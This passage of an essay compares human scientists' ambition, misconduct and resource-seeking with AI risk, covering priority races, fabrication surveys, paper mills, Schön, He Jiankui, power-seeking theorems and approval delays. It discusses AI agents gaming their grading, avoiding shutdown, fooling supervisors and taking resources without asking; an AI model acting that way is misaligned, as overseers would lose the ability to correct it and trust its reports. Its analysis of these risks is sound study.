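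The real pattern seems more uneven than this. Li and colleagues found that a few discoveries had many finders and most had few, both in their own data and in three other collections, including Merton's. Those with few finders may depend much more on one person.

A discovery that others would eventually make may still come much later without its first discoverer. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900, when other botanists first reached similar results. When rediscovery is quick, the second finder may be just as exceptional as the first. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, which shows that neither was indispensable but not that an average mathematician could have done it.

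Multiple discovery also changes what we can conclude from a scientist's drive. If a rival would have published the same result a year later, a scientist who works day and night may win the credit but speed up the discovery by only a year.

### Selecting from the top of the tail

Shockley concluded from his figures that managers should hire the most productive researchers, since a laboratory might pay its best researcher twice as much as an average one and get ten times the output. But hiring this way also selects for whatever helped those researchers produce so much.

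An example with invented numbers shows how selection would work. Suppose 10% of researchers are relentless, which multiplies their output by about 1.65, and everything else, such as ability and luck, matters more, with each standard deviation multiplying output by about 2.7.

| Researchers selected for output | Share who are relentless |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% |
| The top 1 in 37 | 25% |
| The top 1 in 540 | 34% |
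| The top 1 in 19,000 | 45% |
| The top 1 in 1.7 million | 57% |

In the first few rows, most of the top researchers aren't relentless. People who don't pursue their goals to an extreme can therefore produce very rare results, and a list of great discoveries doesn't show that such pursuit is necessary. But relentless people become more common among those selected as the selection gets stricter, even though nobody is selecting for relentlessness. A developer who chose among a huge number of AI systems by output alone could select far more strictly than any university.

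Selecting for output makes relentless researchers more common only if relentlessness raises output. If relentless researchers were bad enough at Shockley's fourth step, deciding when to stop, selecting for output would make them rarer. The surveys of psychologists suggest that those who like hard work are cited more.

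## What ambition does to honesty and safety in science

Scientists can raise their output by working hard or by cutting corners. Few ever get a chance at great power, but nearly all can rush an experiment or leave out an awkward result, and doing so may win them a job or a prize. Their behavior when the rewards are large is therefore good evidence of how restrained they stay under pressure.

### Credit for being first

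Under the priority rule, the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Merton argued in 1957 that this credit is all a scientist owns, because publishing a finding lets everyone else use it. He described the credit as "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result (quoted in Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*).

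Merton thought that rewarding scientists for finding something new and telling people quickly produced both hard work and cheating. New discoveries are scarce, and a scientist who has learned to value originality above everything else but can't achieve it honestly has a motive to fake it, steal it or accuse a rival of theft. Merton didn't blame this on vanity, because modest scientists also fought over who was first, and their friends joined in with nothing to gain. In 1712 the Royal Society appointed a committee to decide whether Newton or Leibniz had invented calculus first. Newton, the society's president, secretly drafted the report that found in his favor.

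### Races to solve a protein

Darwin complained that naming a species after the first person to describe it encouraged hasty and careless work. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein tested this idea on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each shape comes with objective quality scores, including a measure of the finest detail the data can show, so they could compare the quality of thousands of projects.

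They also needed to know how promising each protein had looked beforehand, so they predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure in its first three years. The predictions used only what a scientist could have known at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explained about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but that was enough to separate attractive projects from dull ones.

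Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. Teams were over 60% more likely to race each other to solve the promising proteins, though even these led to a race only about 10% of the time. Scientists finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, when projects otherwise took about 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The structures they deposited were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

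The difficulty of solving promising proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, since accounting for their size and complexity reduced it by only about 10%. Careless scientists choosing the exciting projects doesn't fully explain the gap either. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the promising ones were still about half a standard deviation worse.

Publicly funded "structural genomics" groups provide better evidence that competition was responsible. Their job is to fill gaps in the archive, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. In their work, quality fell less steeply as a structure's promise rose. In a separate experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project if they believed it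 was very competitive.

Other teams later redid many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and that having the first teams slow down would have been cheaper.

Losing a race to publish does less harm than scientists fear. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in which at least two teams had deposited the same structure in an archive before a rival's became public. The losing papers got 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of the two papers' total. But 822 structural biologists surveyed about a similar situation expected the loser to get 59% fewer. They also put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, although it was about 3% in the archive. Newcomers had more reason to worry, because losing reduced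 citations to their later work by 34%, compared with 16% for veterans.

These scientists compromised only a little under pressure. Their rushed structures were imprecise rather than false, and anyone could look up how imprecise each one was. The results also bear on the dispute between Gillen and MacDermott about whether hard problems weaken a researcher's boundaries. Here, the reward for finishing first seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the problem.

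### How many scientists invent results

Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined surveys of scientists about misconduct. About 2% admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, and about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified results.

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a much higher figure. Of 6,813 researchers surveyed in the Netherlands, an estimated 8.3% had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years. The survey used randomized response, a method that lets people confess without exposing themselves.

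In a simple version with invented numbers, 1,000 people each roll a die in secret. Anyone who rolls a 1 must answer yes, anyone who rolls a 6 must answer no, and the rest tell the truth. About 167 people will answer yes because they rolled a 1. If 222 people answer yes in total, then about 55 of the 667 truthful answers, or roughly 8%, were confessions, but nobody can tell which of the 222 they were.

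Surveys can understate misconduct because guilty people may lie or not reply. Only 21% replied at the Dutch institutions where the researchers could calculate a response rate. Fanelli found fewer admissions when surveys used the words "fabrication" or "falsification" than when they used milder ones like "modification".

Surveys can also overstate misconduct. In randomized-response surveys, a few people who misunderstand the instructions can noticeably inflate a small total. Surveys that ask about colleagues count the same offender several times. If 2% of scientists have falsified data and each scientist knows the work of eight others well enough to notice, about 15% will know an offender. Fanelli's two figures may therefore describe the same amount of misconduct.

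Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) complain in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* that researchers often confuse how many people have used a questionable practice with how often it is used. A count of people treats someone who did it once the same as someone who does it in every paper.

### Papers for sale

Some scientists now buy fraudulent papers. Businesses called paper mills produce fake or very poor research in bulk, and brokers place it in journals, sometimes with the help of editors. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) describes a study of this trade by Richardson and several colleagues. They found that the yearly number of suspected paper-mill products has been doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles doubles every 15 years. They estimate that journals will eventually retract only about one in four paper-mill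 products.

Some of the growth may come from people looking harder, because the count depends on which papers experts have flagged. But the researchers think there could be 100 times as many of these papers as they have identified, according to The New York Times (2025).

Richardson explains the incentive with a game in which five players each have $10 and can put it into a shared pot. The pot grows by half, and the players split it equally. If everyone contributes, each makes a profit of $5. If one player keeps the $10, that player makes $12 and the others make $2 each. Scientists who buy papers likewise benefit from the trust that honest researchers have built up.

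People who buy papers want publications rather than discoveries, much as some AI agents game their grading instead of doing the task. This sort of fraud seems to be more common where cheating is easy than where the problems are hardest. The team also found that retraction rates varied widely among closely related fields of RNA biology, and Richardson suspects that paper mills prefer fields where they can fill in a standard template with new details.

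### Schön's repeated noise

Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Laboratories in 1998. By 2002 he and his collaborators had published more than ninety articles, according to EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research*. He reported making organic crystals behave as superconductors and lasers, and building a transistor from a single layer of molecules. Physicists had hoped for results like these, which could have led to much smaller and cheaper electronics.

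The usual checks failed for years. Leading journals accepted Schön's papers, and most of his coauthors hadn't watched the crucial measurements. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results, but people could easily suppose he was just better at preparing the samples. Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct* reports that managers learned of some problems in the autumn of 2001 but blamed them on sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

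In the spring of 2002, university physicists noticed that Schön's graphs from different experiments had the same noise. Noise is random, so two independent experiments should never produce identical noise. Bell Labs asked a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford to investigate. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data. The committee cleared his coauthors of misconduct, and Bell Labs fired him.

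Merton was right that other experts would test important claims, but they took about four years to expose Schön. An obscure fraud would probably last longer because fewer people would try to build on it. Schön's case also shows the limits of treating scientific fraud as a sign of someone relentlessly pursuing a goal. A false report of a transistor can win its author a prize, but it is useless to someone who needs the transistor. A machine trying hard to cure cancer would have no reason to fool itself about its results, although it might have reasons to fool its supervisors.

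### The gene-edited twins

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, wanted to create the first gene-edited babies. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman didn't. His team used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to try to disable a gene called CCR5 in the couples' embryos, because most strains of HIV use the protein this gene encodes to enter cells. One woman had twin girls from the edited embryos in 2018, and another had a child from an edited embryo the following year.

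The children didn't need the edit, because clinics can already keep a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm before fertilization. One twin also kept a normal copy of the gene, and so probably gained little or no protection while still facing the risk of unintended genetic changes. The team knew about the normal copy before transferring the embryo and went ahead with the parents' agreement.

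Chinese rules had forbidden clinics to do this since 2003, but breaking them carried no criminal penalty. Government investigators later said that He had forged his ethics approval and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because the rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none spoke out publicly.

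A journalist found the trial in a public register and broke the story in November 2018, after the twins' birth. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned the work, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later changed its criminal law to ban the practice explicitly.

Although He Jiankui deceived fewer scientists than Schön did, his case is more worrying. Rivals can retest a false claim and journals can retract it, but the twins will have edited genes for life. Peer review and replication come too late to prevent harm done during an experiment.

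By 2018 many laboratories had the skills to do what He Jiankui did, and nearly all of them held back, whether because of values or rules. But restraint by nearly all laboratories isn't enough when a single team can do the damage. If 1,000 teams each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking such a rule, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

### How bad methods spread without cheating

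Science can become less reliable even if every scientist is honest. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories whose members never cheat. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, of which only 10% are true, and publishes the new ones that test positive. Laboratories differ in effort, meaning how much care they take to avoid false positives. The chance that a false hypothesis tests positive is

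false-positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Here W is the chance of detecting a true hypothesis and e is effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. The simulation starts with W at 0.8 and e at 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Careful work is also slower, so laboratories that take more care start fewer studies. The model's formulas give these results for a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses:

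| Effort | False hypotheses that test positive | Published findings that are false | Papers per 1,000 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 36% | 78 |
| 15 | 20% | 69% | 199 |
| 1 | 67% | 88% | 680 |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. At each step, an old laboratory closes and a successful one produces a new laboratory, which copies its methods with occasional small random changes. Publications determine success, so careless methods spread. Nobody has to decide to be careless, because students can sincerely learn the habits of a supervisor who got a job by publishing a lot.

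Smaldino and McElreath then let the simulated laboratories replicate each other's studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from that finding. Effort still collapsed, even when half of all studies were replications, because some careless laboratories avoided being caught and did better than the rest.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt et al., 2023) rebuilt the model from its description and found a mistake in the original code. Smaldino and McElreath, who made the mistake, were coauthors. In the corrected model, laboratories that can choose how often they replicate go through a period of doing almost nothing but replications, because these are easy to publish. They eventually return to careless new work, so the original conclusion stands.

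The evidence from real laboratories is weaker than the evidence from the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. That figure didn't improve despite decades of complaints, but it didn't fall either, as it might have if selection were steadily making methods worse.

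If the model is right, a developer who chose AI systems by output alone could end up with careless ones as well as relentless ones.

### How far restraint bends

Even by the Dutch estimate, more than 90% of researchers had not fabricated or falsified anything in three years. They could probably have got away with it, since *Addressing researcher fraud* describes peer review and replication as generally ineffective at detecting or deterring fraud. Most scientists therefore seem to have values that keep them honest without much policing. But some may have had little need to invent data, since an honest scientist can often get a publishable paper by emphasizing the results that worked. The few who get caught may also lose their careers, which could deter people even if the risk of being caught is small.

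Smaller lapses are much more common. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found that 51% of the Dutch researchers frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices, such as citing selectively or saying too little about a study's flaws. The odds of doing so were 22% higher for each standard deviation increase in pressure to publish. Together with the protein races, this suggests that researchers show at least a little less restraint as the rewards rise.

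The Dutch survey found no clear link between pressure to publish and fabrication or falsification, but its estimate was imprecise. For each standard-deviation increase in pressure, the odds of such fraud could be anywhere from 25% lower to 59% higher, so pressure may increase serious fraud as much as it increases minor lapses.

Researchers who agreed more strongly with the norms of science were less likely to admit to fabrication or falsification, with odds about a fifth lower for each standard deviation of agreement. Those who thought reviewers were likely to catch misconduct had odds more than a third lower. Conscience and fear of exposure may both keep scientists honest, but the second link could also run the other way, because someone who has published invented data without getting caught has good reason to think that reviewers miss things.

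## Whether the need for experiments pushes researchers to acquire resources

Scientists who want results sooner can cut corners or get more equipment, staff and computers. A machine that thinks very fast may need these things even more than people do, because it would still have to wait for cells to grow and samples to bake. If hard science gives every capable researcher a strong reason to gather resources, Yudkowsky's worry applies to a machine doing cancer research as well as to one seeking conquest.

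### What faster thinking is worth

Suppose a project consists of thinking and experiments, with no overlap between them. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (thinking share ÷ thinking speed-up + experiment share ÷ experiment speed-up)

If a project's time is split evenly between experiments and thinking, and the researcher starts to think 100 times faster, the project takes 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5, or 0.505, of its original time, so it finishes only about twice as fast.

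| Thinking | Experiments | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | Unchanged | 1.33 times faster |
| Unchanged | 2 times faster | 1.33 times faster |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 1.98 times faster |
| 200 times faster | Unchanged | 1.99 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 2 times faster | 3.92 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 10 times faster | 18 times faster |

A researcher who thinks at human speed gains equally from doubling the speed of thinking or the speed of experiments. Once thinking is 100 times faster, doubling its speed again barely helps, while doubling the speed of experiments nearly doubles the speed of the whole project, so laboratories become more valuable than faster thinking.

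In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the same arithmetic to reading papers and thinking of hypotheses. If these take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total time. He describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. Much of the company's speed came from bringing that work in-house.

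More laboratories don't always help, though. Ten benches can cut the time for 100 independent one-week tests from 100 weeks to ten, but they help much less if each test depends on the result of the last. Measuring how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however many hospitals take part.

Faster thinking can also reduce the need for experiments. If the machine in the example chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, it would get the same 3.92-fold speed-up without new benches. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, predicts that AI will do this by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments. It also predicts that AI will reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

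But it also predicts very strong incentives to buy equipment and run more experiments. Those incentives would affect the AI's owners at least as much as the AI. A company that had paid for a brilliant AI and saw it waiting for test results would probably buy it a bigger laboratory, so the AI might gain many resources without seeking any.

### Plans that depend on the results

People could most easily control a machine's resources if it wrote down its whole plan in advance, including everything it would need. But the world is too chaotic for that, as Nate Soares pointed out in his 2022 reply to Ngo's challenge. If a project needs 50 experiments in a row, each with three possible results, a complete plan would have to cover 3⁵⁰ sequences of results, or about 700 billion trillion, although the researchers will see only one of them.

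Soares compared research to chess, where a program can't list its moves before the game because they depend on the opponent's replies. A system that only answers questions would therefore either fail, recommend running a reasoner that responds to events, or ask for each new result and give only the next step. In the last two cases, people would still have to trust a reasoner working in real time.

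A reasoner that responds to events learns what equipment it needs as it works, so nobody can approve the full list at the start. Someone can still approve each request as it comes, and the reasoner can respond to test results without the power to buy anything.

Soares thought it possible that fast trial and error could cure cancer. If it could, the planning would be less worrying, but the laboratories would matter more. If one candidate treatment in a million works, a laboratory that tests 1,000 a day will need about 1,000 days on average to find one, while ten such laboratories will need about 100. But people can calculate this need beforehand and decide how many laboratories to provide.

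### Bigger machines

Physicists have shown how much equipment a scientist can come to want. In the early 1930s Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, developed the cyclotron, a machine that uses a magnet to bend charged particles into a spiral and speeds them up on each turn. For a given magnetic field, doubling the machine's diameter quadruples the energy a particle can reach.

Lawrence's first working model of the cyclotron was small enough to hold in one hand. He had a 27-inch machine in 1932, a 37-inch one in 1937 and a 60-inch one in 1939. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation promised him $1.15 million toward a 184-inch one. He raised money from foundations, companies and wealthy donors, and he often emphasized that his machines could make radioactive materials for medicine.

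The larger machines led to important discoveries, including plutonium, but Lawrence also missed some he already had the equipment to make. In April 1932, in Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with protons that had less energy than Lawrence's had reached. They knew from theory that lower energies might be enough. Two years later, in Paris, Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie discovered artificial radioactivity without an accelerator. Lawrence's team had been producing it without noticing. Resources helped with many problems in nuclear physics, but a good idea could sometimes substitute for them.

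The Superconducting Super Collider was a much larger request. American physicists wanted an underground ring 54 miles around to smash protons together and study the basic laws of matter. President Reagan approved it in 1987. Politicians in many states supported the project while they hoped to win the jobs, but much of that support faded after the government chose Texas as the site. The expected cost rose from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, the hoped-for foreign money didn't come, and some physicists in other fields told Congress that it could spend the money better elsewhere. Congress canceled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

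The collider's supporters lobbied hard, lost, and found other work. Some of them joined CERN, the European physics laboratory, which discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 with a smaller machine. Most wanted only to understand nature, but they still needed a lot of resources to do it. They stayed harmless because other people had to agree to pay, and because they accepted the decision when those people refused.

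The effort behind each advance also seems to be growing. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found the same trend in farming, medicine and other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this the "fishing out" effect, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. It also accounts for researchers hindering each other, and estimates that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress.

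Bloom and colleagues measured research effort rather than laboratory space. AI can directly supply any extra thinking that progress needs, but it will also need more equipment if progress requires more experiments.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the planet into computers to do it. His story raises the general question of whether an agent with almost any goal would gain by seeking power.

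Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered a precise version of this question. They considered an agent that moves among a finite number of situations, each with a score called a reward, and always follows the best course of action for those rewards. Its power in a situation is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

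Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off forever can expect 0.5, because it has to accept whatever reward that state has. An agent that can choose between two places can expect about 0.67, because it can take the better of two random numbers. The second agent has more power because it has more options.

A simplified version of the paper's main example shows why most goals favor keeping options open. An agent can end up permanently switched off, in one spot in a left-hand room, or in either of two spots in a right-hand room. It cares only about its long-run average reward. If four different rewards are randomly assigned to these four outcomes, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward.

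| Where the agent does best | Share of shufflings |
|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 in 4 |
| Left-hand room | 1 in 4 |
| Right-hand room | 2 in 4 |

The agent therefore avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the shufflings. Turner and colleagues' general proof pairs goals. Whenever a set of rewards makes the smaller group of options best, swapping some of the rewards makes the larger group best, so the larger group is best at least half the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guarantee from half to three-quarters in their example. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

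Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would gather resources at other people's expense. They said that they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others. Their theorems apply to agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do, even when they outperform people. A later chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to trained systems.

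The theorems also require the larger group of options to contain a match for every option in the smaller one. A free laboratory that you can leave idle would meet this condition, since you could still do whatever you could do before. A stolen laboratory probably wouldn't, because you might lose your colleagues' help. And developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

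In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the goals it has, so knowing that most ways of shuffling those goals would make it avoid shutdown reveals little about what it will do. The shuffled goals would matter more if training could easily have produced them instead, but that depends on which goals training tends to produce, which can't be determined by counting the possible shuffles.

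Thorstad also imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most sets of rewards favor going there. Developers could then make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, but then the number of options no longer predicts its behavior.

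Even an agent that values having options may not want to disempower people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with.

Thorstad takes the most extreme example of the need for experiments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible comes up with millions of promising compounds, then gives every living person tumors to test the compounds. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. He thinks Russell's story assumes a machine too primitive to understand what people mean by their instructions.

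GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can recognize the harm. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do if a shortage of test subjects were delaying a cure it had worked on for months. Thorstad does establish that the theorems don't prove a system would be willing to seize power just because it finds power useful. How often real systems would seize it depends on what else they value.

### Where research is slow now

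AI is already shifting delays in science toward laboratory work. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

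Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The researchers recruited people through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and scientists' own estimates of hours saved aren't very reliable.

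Codreanu told Hall that fields differ a great deal. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a new protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does.

Other AI companies have found a similar pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic estimates that current AI could roughly double output in computational fields and that future AI could raise scientific output up to 16-fold, with laboratory work limiting biology and chemistry. By the formula above, a 16-fold speed-up is possible only if no more than about 6% of the work continues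 at its old pace.

### Laboratories that run overnight

Robots can greatly shorten some experiments. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where machines mix powders, bake them, scan the products with X-rays and use each result to choose the next experiment. The laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If thinking and experiments both become 100 times faster, so does the whole project, and the bottleneck in the first table disappears.

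The A-Lab's speed hasn't made its results reliable. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

More recent laboratories let AI do more of the interpretation. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google has connected an AI agent to a liquid-handling robot. Its software keeps a running model of the bench, including the robot arm's position and the amount of liquid in each well, and checks every plan for collisions and other mistakes. In one test the agent seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognize its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

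This is the kind of reasoner Soares had in mind, since it responds to results nobody could have listed in advance. But it can affect only one lab bench, and people still review its designs and supervise the robot.

*Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), an announcement from the Swedish university Chalmers, describes an AI system that identifies questions about yeast, proposes experiments and learns from the results. Riddle (2026) reports in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has a laboratory in the United States where robots replace the benches. These systems are still narrow. James Zou, who builds AI research tools at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can mostly automate some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the equipment can be prohibitively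 expensive.

### Asking and taking

A researcher who needs more resources can ask whoever controls them or take them without permission. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues' definition of power doesn't distinguish between the salary and the robbery, since it measures only what an agent can do next. Whether the agent asks or takes matters more to everyone else than how much it gets. The Super Collider's physicists asked Congress for billions of dollars, and Congress could refuse.

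Having to ask for resources is a real check on researchers only if the people who decide understand the request. A physicist who exaggerates a machine's medical benefits or underestimates its cost may get money that better-informed funders would have refused. He Jiankui got around ethics review by forging his approval. An AI that was much more persuasive than its funders might get nearly everything it wanted by asking.

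Asking for approval also takes time, which slows a fast thinker proportionally more. Suppose a project is 40% thinking, 40% experiments and 20% waiting for approval. If thinking becomes 100 times faster and experiments ten times faster, the project finishes about four times as fast, and waiting takes up 82% of the remaining time. Without the wait, it would finish about 23 times as fast. Even if the machine had no reason to avoid the delay, its owners might, especially if a rival had stopped asking for approval.

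When the A-Lab runs out of an ingredient, the robots stop and a graduate student gets a message. Its owners could avoid this delay by letting the software order supplies. They could keep some control by setting a budget and a list of permitted purchases, and requiring approval only for orders outside those limits.

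## Whether researchers' restraint comes from limits or from values

David Thorstad is probably right that he wouldn't rob a bank, but he has never had a guaranteed way to escape punishment, and few scientists have either. Most scientists behave well, but their circumstances also make misconduct difficult, so their good behavior alone doesn't show whether their restraint comes from limits or from values.

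Suppose a biologist could finish her project a year early by taking samples from a rival's freezer, but doesn't. She may have no key, or she may expect the university to find out and fire her. She may be tired, or want to get home to her children more than she wants the result. Or she may not want to ruin the work of the student who collected the samples. An observer sees the same thing in each case, and can learn her reason only if her situation changes.

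| Source of restraint | Change in her situation | What she does if this was her only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | She gets a key | Takes the samples |
| Fear of punishment | Nobody could ever find out | Takes the samples |
| Fatigue and competing wants | An assistant will fetch them while she is at home | Takes the samples |
| Caring about others | Any of the above | Leaves them alone |

A very capable AI that never tires and can avoid detection would be like a biologist with the key, the secrecy and the assistant all at once.

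### A genie that could end malaria

In the supplement on laziness to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a genie to people who claim to have no great ambitions. The genie removes several of these limits at once, and it lists every side effect of a wish, starting with the ones the wisher would care about most. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so most people could presumably be persuaded to use the genie to wipe it out.

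If the person says yes, then effort, cost and ignorance had been keeping their ambitions small. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because someone who would change the whole world if nothing stood in the way isn't really content with it. But a large aim need not be harmful, and the genie's list lets the person refuse any wish that would hurt people. To find out whether the person would also do harm, you would have to change the list. If the list began with a famine in a neighboring country, many people would look for a different wish. Only concern for others could explain that, since the genie has removed the other obstacles.

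So limits may restrict how much people aim for, while values restrict how much harm they will do to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends only on the claim about limits, because they expect an AI to want things that people don't.

In 2013, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, pioneered the use of CRISPR to build gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a whole wild population and might make mosquitoes hostile to the malaria parasite. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that Esvelt almost immediately argued against using the tool for profit before it had proper safeguards. He now works on gene drives that can't spread globally. In 2016 he questioned whether anyone has "the right to run an experiment" that would affect the whole world if it went wrong. Better forecasts would ease his worry about mistakes but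 wouldn't give him the right to decide for everyone.

### Von Neumann at the wheel

Readers of the 2021 conversation with Ngo argued about whether John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of a reflective genius, lived like an efficient planner. One reader doubted it because von Neumann was terrified of dying at the end of his life, yet a friend joked that he could count anything but calories. He also sang while driving, turned the wheel in time to the music, and supposedly wrecked a car about once a year.

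Another reader argued in von Neumann's defense that overeating could be a reasonable trade for someone who cares mainly about doing science while his mind is at its best, and that changing a habit takes attention he could spend on mathematics. The first reader replied that von Neumann could surely have had about as much fun with less risk of death. A recollection that Putera quoted in another online discussion is inconclusive. In it, von Neumann arrived early, stayed late and never wasted time, but when someone wanted an abstract of no more than 200 words, he counted every word instead of estimating.

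The two readers were arguing about how efficiently he pursued his goals, not about how he treated other people. His driving endangered other people as well as himself. Around 1950 he also favored a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and *Life* magazine's obituary quotes him asking why America shouldn't bomb the Russians that same day. He couldn't order an attack, and the presidents who could didn't, so the restraint in this case came from other people.

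Von Neumann thought about restraint, at least as a problem for civilization. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which he wrote that what people could do is no guide to what they should do. He saw no general cure for the dangers of technology and put his hope in "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

### Leaving Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard General Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home.

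Leaving was harder for Rotblat than staying. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that security agents had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that parts of it were invented, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was able to continue, and fear of punishment would have kept him at work, so his values best explain why he stopped. He left when his only reason for joining no longer applied.

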